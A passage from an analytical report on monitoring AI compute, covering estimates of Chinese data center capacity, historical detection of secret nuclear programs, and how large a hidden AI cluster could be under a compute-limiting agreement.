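| Tuoli County, Xinjiang | 75,000P | 12,500P operating | 17% |
| Envision campus, Inner Mongolia | 800 MW | 120 MW built | 15% |
| Inner Mongolia, all projects | 731.1 billion yuan | 54.5 billion yuan in operating projects | 7% |

The Tuoli figures come from 于, and the regional ones come from Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026). The Envision figures come from a SemiAnalysis site visit reported in Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. The Yiwu share may be slightly too high because the plan covers one cluster, while the operating figure covers the whole county.

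Many of the projects are only a year or two old, so these shares are not completion rates. Tuoli expected to build 30,000P during 2026, and Envision built its first 120 MW in less than a year. But treating the planned figures as operating capacity would overstate that capacity by a factor of 3 to 13.

A project's budget can help show what its petaflop figure measures. A 16,000-petaflop project that broke ground in Tuoli in January 2026 has a budget of 2.2 billion yuan (about $320 million), or about $20,000 per petaflop, according to Seetao's *Xinjiang Tacheng Intelligent Computing Center starts construction* (2026). If each petaflop represented one H100, the budget would not cover even the chips at their 2024 prices of $25,000 to $32,000. A budget of about $40,000 per H100-equivalent, which would follow if the figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, is more plausible. The builder may also expect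 to buy cheaper chips.

### Counting projects across the country

Bloomberg looked closely at two regions. In June 2025, the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American nonprofit that works on technology competition, tried to cover the whole country in *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*. The report identified 207 AI data centers that Chinese organizations owned and had announced before March 2025. It classed 106 as operational and 101 as announced.

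The researchers searched public Chinese sources for sites described as "intelligence computing centers" or "supercomputing centers" and used for machine learning or similar work. Where they could, they recorded each site's address, status, dates, capacity, owner, operator and technology suppliers. Every province-level region except Tibet had at least one site. Two sites were abroad, in Jakarta and in Pasig in the Philippines.

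This method finds projects whose owners want publicity. Local governments announce such centers to attract companies and to show progress toward national targets, so their figures probably tend to be too high. A private company's data center is easier to miss if the owner doesn't use either term.

A researcher at an institute affiliated with the Chinese government counted more than 250 sites by mid-2024. Strider's count can be compared only loosely with this one, because Strider and SCSP describe the 250 sites in one place as built or under construction and in another as built or announced. If both lists used the same definition, Strider would have found at most 83% of the sites.

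The study's main capacity figure, more than 750 EFLOPS (750,000P), includes planned computing power as well as what China already has. About 395 EFLOPS belongs to announced sites and 350 to operational ones. Even the operational figure can include unbuilt capacity, because the researchers counted a site as operational if any phase was running and used the maximum planned capacity for all of its phases. A site with one of five buildings finished would therefore count in full.

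Strider and SCSP acknowledge that many of the sites may take five to ten years to reach full capacity. They also combined figures for different numerical precisions because most sources didn't specify the precision. The 750 EFLOPS figure is thus an upper estimate of what the listed projects might eventually provide, not evidence that China had already exceeded its 2025 target of 105 EFLOPS for AI.

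The list's 750 EFLOPS may still be much less than the country's total. If that figure is in 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 760,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI describes its median smuggling estimate of 660,000 as roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million by the end of 2025. Even if every site on the list had been finished by then, the list would have accounted for less than half of that total. The list can therefore understate China's compute even if it overstates individual sites, because it leaves out other data centers.

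The researchers also identified 318 owners, operators and technology providers, of which 228 were companies. They then looked up the companies' direct parents, which produced a list of 856 organizations. They could do this because Chinese registration records show shareholders, but the search is hard to check because the publishers share their sources only on request.

### Huawei's campus at Horinger

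Satellite images can show which stage a Chinese site has reached when public documents don't. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a Huawei campus near Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, building by building. Its August 2026 estimate for the campus is 170 MW of IT power and about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

| Date | What happened | IT power in operation |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Clearing began after an official ceremony | 0 |
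| June 2025 | Building 1 operating | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | Building 4 operating | 87 MW |
| August 2026 | Building 5 operating | 170 MW |
| December 2026 | Building 2 expected to operate | 216 MW |
| February 2028 | Building 6 expected to operate | 351 MW |

A finished building isn't necessarily running, so Epoch AI looks for signs of activity in satellite images. Some satellites photograph each color at a slightly different moment, so a spinning fan leaves colored streaks. Epoch AI saw these streaks on the cooling towers of three buildings. In March 2026 it also saw what looked like water vapor above Building 1 but none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it. Epoch AI concluded that Building 4 was not yet running at full capacity.

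Epoch AI's forecast of when Building 2 will start operating combines images with a local government record. The images showed little construction activity there by August, and around September 23 a local government announced that the building had received its "completion acceptance filing." Epoch AI took this to mean that the structure was complete and allowed another three months to install the servers. The filing is good evidence that the building exists, but the forecast start date depends on the three-month assumption.

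*China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article in the Spanish technology publication Xataka, gives more figures from Epoch AI's full report on the site. The cooling equipment of four buildings, including Building 2, could support 286 MW. This is between two other clues to the site's size, a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators.

The 286 MW is the buildings' capacity, not what Huawei has installed. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use in the surrounding development zone. This gives 217 MW for the four buildings, almost exactly the forecast for December. But the 76% is an average for the zone. If Huawei had filled every rack in its three operating buildings, their IT power would be about 224 MW instead of 170 MW.

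Epoch AI estimates from Huawei's chip sales, according to Xataka, that the site has 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, and 8,000 older 910B chips. The 910C is about 76% as fast as an H100, so the 910Cs alone would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates that Alibaba's data center in Hebei province has 169 MW of IT power, almost the same as Huawei's Horinger site, but compute equivalent to only 32,000 H100s. Epoch AI thinks Alibaba uses Nvidia's H20 there, a slower chip made to comply with export controls. An energy-saving review that gave both sites' electricity use would make them look equal, although Horinger has 2.5 times as much compute.

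Attribution is easier at Horinger because Huawei itself announced the campus. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger site elsewhere in Inner Mongolia, with 123,000 H100-equivalents that "possibly" belong to ByteDance. VNET, the site's Nasdaq-listed developer, has said publicly that the campus is for large language models, but as in Louisiana, the developer's disclosures leave the customer uncertain.

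Official totals provide a rough check on these estimates. 廉 (2026), writing in a Chinese newspaper in June, put Hohhot's computing power at more than 125,000P, 96% of it for AI. Huawei's two operating buildings would have provided about a third of that (41,000P) if the total is measured in 16-bit arithmetic, or about two-thirds if it is measured in 8-bit. Both shares are possible, so the comparison doesn't show which precision the city's total uses.

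The regional total is more informative. Trivium China reports that Inner Mongolia had 277 EFLOPS of AI compute in May. By the autumn, Epoch AI's estimates for the Huawei and VNET sites added up to 202 EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and 404 in 8-bit. The 8-bit figure is well above the total for the whole region, so the official number is probably in 16-bit, though both sites may have grown after May. The Tuoli budget suggested 8-bit, so Chinese governments may not all count petaflops in the same way.

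### Access to Chinese records

Foreign researchers have lost some access to Chinese databases. In 2023, CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic papers, suspended parts of its service for many foreign universities, and commercial databases of company records became harder to use from abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported that year that American think tank studies based on public Chinese data had helped prompt the restrictions. A revised counter-espionage law that took effect in July 2023 covers documents and data related to national security. That phrase is vague enough to make Chinese research firms cautious about helping foreign clients.

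But many records are still available. Bloomberg found investment approvals and tenders two years after these changes, and Epoch AI used the Horinger completion notice in autumn 2026. The restrictions seem to have affected large, searchable databases more than individual notices on local government websites. An investigator who knows the county and the project's name may still find a document, but a national search like Strider's has become harder.

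A failed search for public records is hard to interpret. Investigators may find no filing because nobody approved the project, because the authority didn't publish the document, or because the website blocks foreign visitors. They can reduce the problem by searching from more than one country and saving copies of what they find, since pages may later disappear.

### Military computing

Strider and SCSP found that 88 of their 856 organizations, or about 10%, had ties to the military, the defense industry or organizations under American restrictions. Fifty-nine had ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), but a tie could be as little as being a registered supplier. A telephone company that sells services to the army would count, even if its data centers served only civilians. The 10% is a share of organizations, so it can't be used to estimate how much of China's AI compute the military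 uses.

A few centers advertise military work. The Chengdu Intelligent Computing Center, which opened in 2022 with an investment of about $1.5 billion, offers "smart military" services such as drone development and combat data analysis. This is good evidence that the center wants military customers, but it doesn't show how many it has or how much computing they use. If the PLA rented capacity at a center like this, the permits and electricity use would look the same as if all the customers were civilian.

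Military procurement notices can reveal what the PLA buys. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University found 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024, so the PLA was still publishing many of them after the restrictions on foreign access began. Strider and SCSP used procurement records to identify the AI company Zhipu as a registered PLA supplier. Such notices are more likely to identify a supplier or software than the building where the military runs that software.

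A data center that the PLA built for its own secret work might not appear in any of these records. China's energy-saving rules exempt projects that involve state secrets from preparing a separate energy report, and its tendering law lets authorities skip a public tender when a project involves national security or state secrets. A large site might still be visible in satellite images, but an analyst would have to recognize it without a filing, a tender or a company name.

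## Earlier secret projects that records exposed or missed

Nobody can count the secret data centers that a search has missed, so older secret projects are more useful for judging public records. Historians now know what existed and can compare it with what outsiders saw at the time. Most of the well-documented cases are nuclear programs. Like AI data centers, the plants that made material for the first nuclear weapons needed large buildings, thousands of workers and a lot of electricity.

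### How the CIA estimated power use in the Urals

In the 1950s, the CIA wanted to know how much nuclear weapons material the Soviet Union was producing. A plant's output is proportional to the electricity it uses, so the agency tried to estimate the power supply of three sites in the Urals. The one at Verkh Neyvinsk enriched uranium, and the one at Kyshtym made plutonium. The CIA didn't know what the third, near Nizhnyaya Tura, was for.

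The CIA already knew roughly where the sites were, although Soviet maps left out the closed cities that housed such work, as *Cold War Atomic Intel* explains. The power supply was harder to learn about because Soviet censors treated information about electricity in the Urals as classified, and the only serious studies of the whole network available to the CIA were two German reports from 1944.

*The Decryption of a Picture*, a 1967 article by Lowenhaupt in the CIA's internal journal, describes how his colleague Charles Reeves solved the problem. In August 1958, Reeves, who had once controlled the flow of electricity around Boston, noticed a photograph of the Urals grid's control room in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. A diagram of power stations, substations and transmission lines covered the wall, but the censor had taped over the names and meters, and someone had cropped the edges.

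Reeves first identified the Kama hydroelectric station, which he could recognize without its name because its lines were connected as in a diagram from a Soviet trade journal. According to Soviet publications, two 220-kilovolt lines ran from Kama to a substation near Sverdlovsk, where they met a third line from the east. He followed these lines across the wall and identified the substation and several other power stations.

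Reeves then checked what the symbols meant. A British delegation had visited two of the stations in 1957 and reported five generators at one and eight at the other. The diagram showed five dots at the first and eight at the second, so he could use the dots to count generators at stations that no foreigner had visited. To find the nuclear sites, he looked for large substations that weren't needed to supply a city.

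The Soviet technical press had reported two 220-kilovolt lines from Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but the photograph showed only one reaching the Sverdlovsk substation. A Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electric power in the Urals gave the length of the first line as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railroad from Nizhnyaya Tura and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, which meant that the line supposedly built for Sverdlovsk was supplying the uranium plant.

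Reeves recalled using 103 items from Soviet newspapers and journals, 4 reports from visiting delegations, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. The CIA also had pictures from camera balloons that had drifted over the region. One showed the route of the power lines from Kama, which helped Reeves place the Sverdlovsk substation. Until then, he hadn't known its location to within 20 miles. Published sources supplied most of the evidence, but he couldn't have been nearly as confident without the secret sources.

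He finished his estimates in April 1959. Three months later, a U-2 spy plane photographed two of the sites.

| Site | Estimated power | Range | What the U-2 photographs showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verkh Neyvinsk | 1,000 MW | 850 to 1,150 MW | Estimate about 10% too high |
| Kyshtym | 150 MW | 105 to 195 MW | Clouds |
| Nizhnyaya Tura | Up to 100 MW | Not given | Substations as Reeves expected |

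The check was another estimate from photographs rather than a meter reading, but it didn't depend on the wall diagram. It also showed that the complex near Nizhnyaya Tura made and stored nuclear weapons, which the power data couldn't show.

Meanwhile, CIA economists estimated how much electricity the region generated, subtracted what ordinary customers used and attributed the rest to the nuclear sites. The CIA's 1961 photographic study, *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, put the region's capacity at about 6,500 MW. A 5% error in that total would be 325 MW, more than twice Reeves's estimate for Kyshtym. Tracing individual power lines avoided this problem, and would avoid it today for anyone who has only a regional total for large loads.

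Soviet publicity helped the CIA elsewhere too. Censors could remove a name from a photograph, but the Soviet government also wanted credit for its power stations. At a Geneva conference in September 1958, its delegates announced a new atomic power station "somewhere in Siberia." Lowenhaupt's *Somewhere in Siberia* calls this the key to understanding how the Soviet Union produced plutonium for weapons.

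But the work was slow. Construction at Verkh Neyvinsk had begun by 1947, about 12 years before Reeves's estimate. American officials had wanted aerial photographs much earlier, but the Secretary of State refused permission for a flight over the Urals in December 1949, according to *Mission to Birch Woods*.

### The Manhattan Project and the missing papers

The Soviet Union learned of the American bomb project partly because American physicists stopped publishing their research on nuclear fission. Scientists discovered fission at the end of 1938 and published nearly 100 papers on it the next year. In 1940, American physicists realized that it might lead to a bomb and agreed to withhold their results.

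Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, was serving as an army lieutenant in 1942 when he looked through recent foreign journals and found that papers on nuclear topics had disappeared. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short article about his life, says he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build a bomb too.

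American scientists hadn't responded to Flyorov's own discovery either, but this was much weaker evidence, because many papers get no response. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, suggests that the Soviet pact with Nazi Germany also gave Americans a reason to ignore the paper. The disappearance of fission research from print was more convincing, because fission had been one of the busiest topics in physics and its leading researchers had all gone quiet at about the same time.

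Flyorov was right, but he couldn't tell from the journals where the project was, how large it was or how close it was to a bomb. He also wasn't the first to warn the Soviet government. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence learned of large British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941. Spies supplied the details, though Flyorov's letter may have made their reports more believable.

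A smaller omission gave away a technical secret after the war. The US government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the project, in August 1945. A later edition left out a remark that fission products had nearly stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, from working. Soviet translators put it back. Restricted Data, a blog on the history of nuclear secrecy, uses the case to argue that people pay more attention to a secret when they notice someone trying to keep it.

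The Manhattan Project's sites were too large to hide from their neighbors. In October 1942, the Army went to the federal court in Knoxville to take land for its uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and about a thousand families had to leave. By 1945 the new town had some 75,000 residents, and one of its plants covered 44 acres. Oak Ridge used around 300 MW at its wartime peak, or about 1% of American electricity.

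A local resident could therefore have known that the government was building something enormous, and where. Its purpose was harder to guess because the Army divided up the work so that most employees didn't know it. In June 1943, the government also asked newspapers not to mention atomic energy. John Raper of the *Cleveland Press* still published an article in March 1944 about the secret laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, and named its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer. But he could only repeat rumors about the scientists' work, including one that they were making a beam that would stop German engines.

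### Iraq's electromagnetic program

In the 1980s, Iraq hid a large nuclear program from governments that had spy satellites. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, put its cost at $5 billion to $10 billion and its staff at 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Both had inspected the program for the United Nations after the 1991 Gulf War.

Iraq's main method was electromagnetic isotope separation. A magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones, which are useful for bombs, follow a tighter curve and land in a different collector. The United States had used it at Oak Ridge and published much of the science. Most experts thought the method too inefficient for anyone to try again, so they weren't looking for it.

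Even the company that built the main plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, didn't know its purpose. exportcontrols.info's *EMIS Procurement* explains that Iraq hired a Yugoslav state company in 1986 and told it that the site would produce heavy military equipment, which accounted for the buildings' high electricity needs. The company's engineers had to leave the plans in an Iraqi office and couldn't return to a group of buildings after handing it over. They noticed that the Iraqi supervisor often had to consult somebody else, but guessed that he was working with a Western European company.

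Tarmiya had a 175 MW substation, enough for a data center with about 92,000 H100s. Two buildings full of transformers flanked the main hall. Yet during the war, American analysts thought the site might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. Its importance became clear by accident, when a pilot diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. The United States bombed the site heavily soon after.

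It took several more kinds of evidence to establish what Tarmiya was for:

- In May 1991, the first inspectors on the ground ruled out centrifuges and missiles. The power supply and layout suggested electromagnetic separation.
- During their visit, an electrical engineer fled Iraq and described a huge electromagnetic program.
- In June, inspectors whom Iraq had kept out of a military compound saw about 100 trucks leaving from the back. They chased and photographed the convoy, which was carrying parts of the separators, while Iraqi guards fired at them.
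- Under pressure from the United Nations, Iraq then declared its enrichment programs and provided drawings.

Iraq was running 8 of a planned 70 separators at Tarmiya when the bombing began. The full plant could have produced enough uranium for one or two bombs a year, though Davis and Kay were unsure whether Iraq could have made it work as designed.

At least one outsider, the physicist Gsponer (2001), disputes that nobody knew. He says he worked out in 1979 that Iraq intended to use this method. His claim is hard to assess because he didn't write his report until 1995, and exportcontrols.info dates Iraq's decision to 1981.

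Analysts missed much more than Tarmiya. The US target list just before the air war contained two nuclear sites, but inspectors eventually found more than 20, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Pentagon said it never attacked one of them, Furat, because it thought the site was a general industrial plant, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected two reactors at Tuwaitha while Iraq developed its separators elsewhere on the site. The agency's routine inspections covered only nuclear material that Iraq had declared.

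After missing a real nuclear program in Iraq, American intelligence became too ready to believe in one that didn't exist. Before the 2003 invasion, it concluded that Iraq had restarted its program, partly because Iraq was buying aluminum tubes that analysts thought were for centrifuges but were actually for rockets. The WMD Commission, which investigated the failure for President Bush, noted that searches after the invasion had found no evidence that Iraq tried to revive the program after 1991. Laurence Silberman, the commission's co-chairman, said that analysts had relied on assumptions from what they saw in 1991, according to the Sun Journal.

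### Who found Natanz

Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz became public much sooner. On August 14, 2002, an Iranian opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, held a press conference about two secret nuclear sites. Jafarzadeh (2002), in *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects*, identified the road and village near Natanz, named two construction companies and gave the Tehran address of a front company, Kala-Electric. He said construction had begun two years earlier, disguised as a project to fight the spread of deserts. Officials had even turned away the province's deputy governor.

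The group cited sources inside the Iranian government, according to Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002), but it wrongly said that the Natanz plant would produce nuclear fuel. ISIS (2002), an American institute that studies nuclear programs, used the group's information to find the site and bought commercial satellite images of it. The institute concluded in December, based on the buildings, that Natanz was more likely a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium. Epoch AI found Amazon's Mississippi data centers in a similar way.

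Several people say the opposition group wasn't the first to find the site. Arms Control Wonk's *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), a blog post by the weapons researcher Jeffrey Lewis, quotes a December 2002 article by the journalist Mark Hibbs. Western officials told Hibbs that American analysts had suspected the site for about a year, based on reconnaissance images and information about Iran's purchases. The officials said the analysts had given the coordinates to the IAEA about six months before his article, or roughly two months before the press conference. Lewis believes that someone then leaked the information to the group. The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* describes a widespread belief that Israeli intelligence was the group's source.

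The evidence that the United States knew first is fairly good. Hibbs published his account within months, and IAEA director Mohamed ElBaradei confirmed the timing of the tip. But intelligence officials have a reason to claim that nothing surprised them. When CIA director George Tenet denied in 2004 that Iran's program had surprised the agency, David Kay called this a familiar way to deflect criticism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Chief Saw No Imminent Threat in Iraq*.

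The evidence for a leak is weaker. Lewis argues that the group's mistake about the plant's purpose shows that it got its information second-hand. But a construction worker or local official could have made the same mistake. The dispute with the deputy governor also sounds like something a local would know, and no satellite could have shown it. The group may have had both a leak and its own informants.

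No public filing led to the discovery of Natanz, whoever found it first. A missing filing wouldn't have proved much either, because Iran's agreement with the IAEA didn't require it to declare a new plant until six months before nuclear material arrived. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) therefore concluded that Iran hadn't broken its treaty commitments by not declaring the building, if no material had gone through the machines there. Iran officially told the IAEA about the plant in September 2002, and ElBaradei visited in February 2003, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update* (2003).

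The satellite images were also easiest to interpret for only a short time, and someone who first looked a few years later would have seen much less. The State Department said in *Briefing by Spokesperson Richard Boucher on Developments in Iran's Nuclear Program* (Boucher, 2002) that workers were building what looked like three large structures below ground level and had started to cover parts of the site with earth.

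### China's unlisted supercomputers

A more recent case involves Chinese supercomputers. The Top500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, but owners choose whether to enter. China once had more machines on the list than any other country, but it stopped submitting its fastest ones as the United States tightened sanctions on Chinese supercomputing centers.

In October 2021, specialists reported that two Chinese machines had reached exascale, or 10^18 calculations per second. One, a new Sunway supercomputer, had reportedly done so by March. Neither was on the Top500 list. Frontier, an American machine, became the first exascale computer on the list in May 2022.

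Chinese scientists described the Sunway machine in detail because they wanted credit for what they had done with it. In November 2021, a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading supercomputing award, for simulating a quantum circuit on it. The team reported using 107,520 processors with 390 cores each, or almost 42 million cores in total. *BaGuaLu*, a 2022 paper, described training very large AI models on more than 37 million cores of the same system.

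These papers revealed the machine's design, approximate size and some of its uses, but couldn't show all its uses, including any military work. The machine's absence from the list was also informative, because China had announced plans for exascale machines years earlier. But China was avoiding publicity rather than trying to hide the machine completely, and a state with a secret AI project could forbid its researchers to publish.

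### How far the comparison holds

The time it took outsiders to learn about these projects varied from months to more than a decade.

| Project | Start | Later event | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Late 1942 | US announcement, August 1945 | Almost 3 years |
| Verkh Neyvinsk | By 1947 | CIA's power estimate, April 1959 | About 12 years |
| Tarmiya | September 1986 | UN inspections, mid-1991 | Almost 5 years |
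| Natanz | About 2000 | Press conference, August 2002 | About 2 years |
| New Sunway machine | Exascale by March 2021 | Public reports, October 2021 | About 7 months |

The events in the table aren't equivalent. Foreign intelligence knew about some of the projects earlier, and the CIA knew that Verkh Neyvinsk existed before it could estimate the plant's power. A typical secret project may also stay hidden longer than those in the table, which can't include the best-hidden ones.

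Even a two-year delay in detection could be too long for AI. An enrichment plant has to run for months or years to produce material for each bomb, so discovering it late can still prevent most of the harm. But a developer could finish training a dangerous AI model in a few months and copy it elsewhere.

Electricity is also a weaker clue to a data center than it was to a Soviet uranium plant. The plant at Verkh Neyvinsk used power equal to about 15% of the Urals region's generating capacity, and few other kinds of site needed that much. In Texas, a 1,000 MW data center would account for about 1% of the state's record demand, and developers have asked to connect hundreds of sites of similar size. A country with a large AI industry could hide a secret data center among commercial ones.

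A site visit might not show whether a data center is legal. Tarmiya looked like a factory from the air, but inspectors on the ground could see that its equipment was wrong for missiles or centrifuges. But a secret data center could have the same chips, cooling and generators as a legal one. Enriching uranium also leaves particles behind. In 2003, the IAEA found traces of enriched uranium at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had renovated it. Computing gives off heat but leaves no such residue, so inspectors would need access to the machines or their records.

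Outsiders can now buy satellite and thermal images, which the CIA lacked in 1958. The best nuclear comparison for a gigawatt data center is a plant like Verkh Neyvinsk, which enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. Centrifuges need roughly one-fiftieth of the electricity for the same enrichment, and Davis and Kay considered even a thousand of them fairly easy to hide.

AI chips are becoming more efficient too. At the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, 1.6 times a year, the power needed for a fixed amount of compute would fall by the same factor of 50 in a little over eight years. A state that needed only as much compute as today's largest sites have could eventually fit it into a building that used about 20 MW. Matching the largest commercial data centers of the time would still require a very large site, because their owners keep adding compute.

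## Whether a deliberately secret AI cluster would be found

No international agreement yet limits how much compute a country can use for AI, so nobody has had to search for a data center that broke one. Researchers have tried to estimate how small a secret site could be before a search would probably miss it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) made the most detailed attempt in *How to Catch a GPU*, published by the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory. They conclude that searchers could find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW, if nobody tries to hide them. If a state does try, they can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

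Ten megawatts corresponds only roughly to 10,000 H100-equivalents. By the figures used earlier, a 10 MW site could run about 5,200 H100s once cooling and other loads are included, or about 15,000 H100-equivalents of the newer chips planned for Fairwater. The limit in megawatts is more stable than the limit in H100-equivalents because detection depends on a site's power and heat.

### Why smaller sites are harder to find

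The cooling equipment that gives a data center away from the air becomes more ordinary as the site gets smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 1,325 to 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

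A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space, but it needs cooling equipment normally found at much larger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a government survey that found cooling towers at 43% of American commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters and at only 3% of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is unusual enough to deserve a closer look.

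At a tenth of that size, the site could use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 H100-equivalents would fit in a 12-meter container, and its cooling would resemble the packaged units on 43% of American commercial buildings. Photographs from aircraft are sharper than satellite images but still show only a building's exterior, and a state can refuse to let the aircraft in.

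Power use becomes less distinctive in the same way. A utility would notice a customer that draws 10 MW day and night, but smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines do this too. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. A 100-kilowatt site would be one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers. The counts in the table's last column come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, who warn that they probably missed some company-owned and Chinese data centers.

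Smaller sites also employ fewer people, so they leave fewer permits, contracts and job postings. Intelligence agencies have other methods, but these have similar limits. Most of a training cluster's network traffic stays inside the building, where outside monitoring can't detect it. Instruments that detect vibration or noise have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

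### The test behind the 10 MW figure

The 10 MW figure rests mostly on one test. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built a classifier that picks out data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

The perfect score on sites above 10 MW is hard to interpret because the number of those sites isn't reported. If there were 10, a classifier that normally misses a quarter of large sites would still have about a 6% chance of finding them all, so the test couldn't firmly rule out that miss rate. With 30 sites, it could, but a classifier that misses one site in ten would still have a 4% chance of a perfect score.

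The evidence about small sites is just as limited. A classifier that finds half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier could start to fail anywhere in that range. The 5,000-chip clusters that Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide would draw about 6 MW, which falls within it.

A more basic problem is that Clymer could test the program only on data centers that people had already identified. His result shows that large sites look different from other buildings when nobody disguises them, but not how many ordinary buildings the program would flag by mistake. The United States has almost 6 million commercial buildings, so in a national search an error rate of 0.1% would produce about 6,000 false leads.

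Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, which they think is enough to show that detection at 10 MW is possible, but not that smaller sites would go undetected. Intelligence agencies may already be better at finding sites than public researchers are.

### What a cluster below the limit could do

A detection limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents is useful only if smaller clusters can't do what an agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for controlling AI. Four would ban training runs above a fixed number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP), with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

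The table shows how long a cluster would take to reach each limit if each H100 achieved 40% of its peak speed of about 10^15 calculations per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Cluster | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

A search that reliably found every cluster above 10 MW would be quite reassuring under the highest limit, because a cluster small enough to escape detection would take years to break the rule. Under the lowest limit, the same search would provide almost no assurance, because a 1 MW cluster could break the rule within a month.

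Aguirre proposes the highest limit, as do Miotti and colleagues, and both proposals would also require licenses for training above 10^25 FLOP. Scher and colleagues propose the lowest, in a draft treaty that would also monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s and their servers use about as much electricity as 20 American homes, so no grid request or air permit would reveal them.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

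A secret cluster still needs chips, and the companies that make them are few and easy to identify. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on a search for data centers. They count fewer than 20 fabrication plants that matter for AI chips.

The chips that companies have already sold are the harder part. Koopmanschap and Barten start with Epoch AI's estimate of 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which they call chips.

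| Owner | Millions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Known company | 15.7 | 78% |
| In China | 1.12 | 6% |
| Other or unknown | 3.36 | 17% |

The last two rows add up to about 4.5 million chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, since a state can't hide more chips than are missing.

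The bound is loose. The step from 4.5 million to one million is a judgment rather than a count, and a million H100-equivalents would fill a site as large as Stargate's Abilene campus. The total of 20.2 million is also uncertain. A 5% error would amount to another million, and Epoch AI's model was about 15% too low for one generation of Nvidia chips.

Tracing chips to their owners also doesn't show where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's early coverage figure of 15%, or about 3 million chips. Even if known companies owned all 3 million, another 12.7 million chips would have a known owner but no known address. A government might be able to direct the use of chips owned by a company on its territory, and those chips would still count as traced. The bound therefore holds only if inspectors also check where the known owners keep their chips.

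Smuggling figures suggest that a gap of this size is realistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or gone missing. That is less than half of its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled into China, so investigators may have documented only a minority of the chips. But smuggled chips aren't necessarily in secret data centers, and ordinary companies may be using most of them.

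The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more optimistic about tracing. In its scenario for an agreement between the United States and China, the two governments find most chips in large data centers and trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the project, says the group expects the governments to find 98.5% of the chips. The other 1.5% of 20.2 million would be about 300,000, which is 30 times the size of the smallest site that Koopmanschap and Barten think searchers could usually find.

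Governments can also track some chips without the other side's records. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* summarizes a press report that American authorities secretly put location trackers in certain shipments, but only those already under investigation. The method therefore doesn't help find smuggled chips that nobody suspected.

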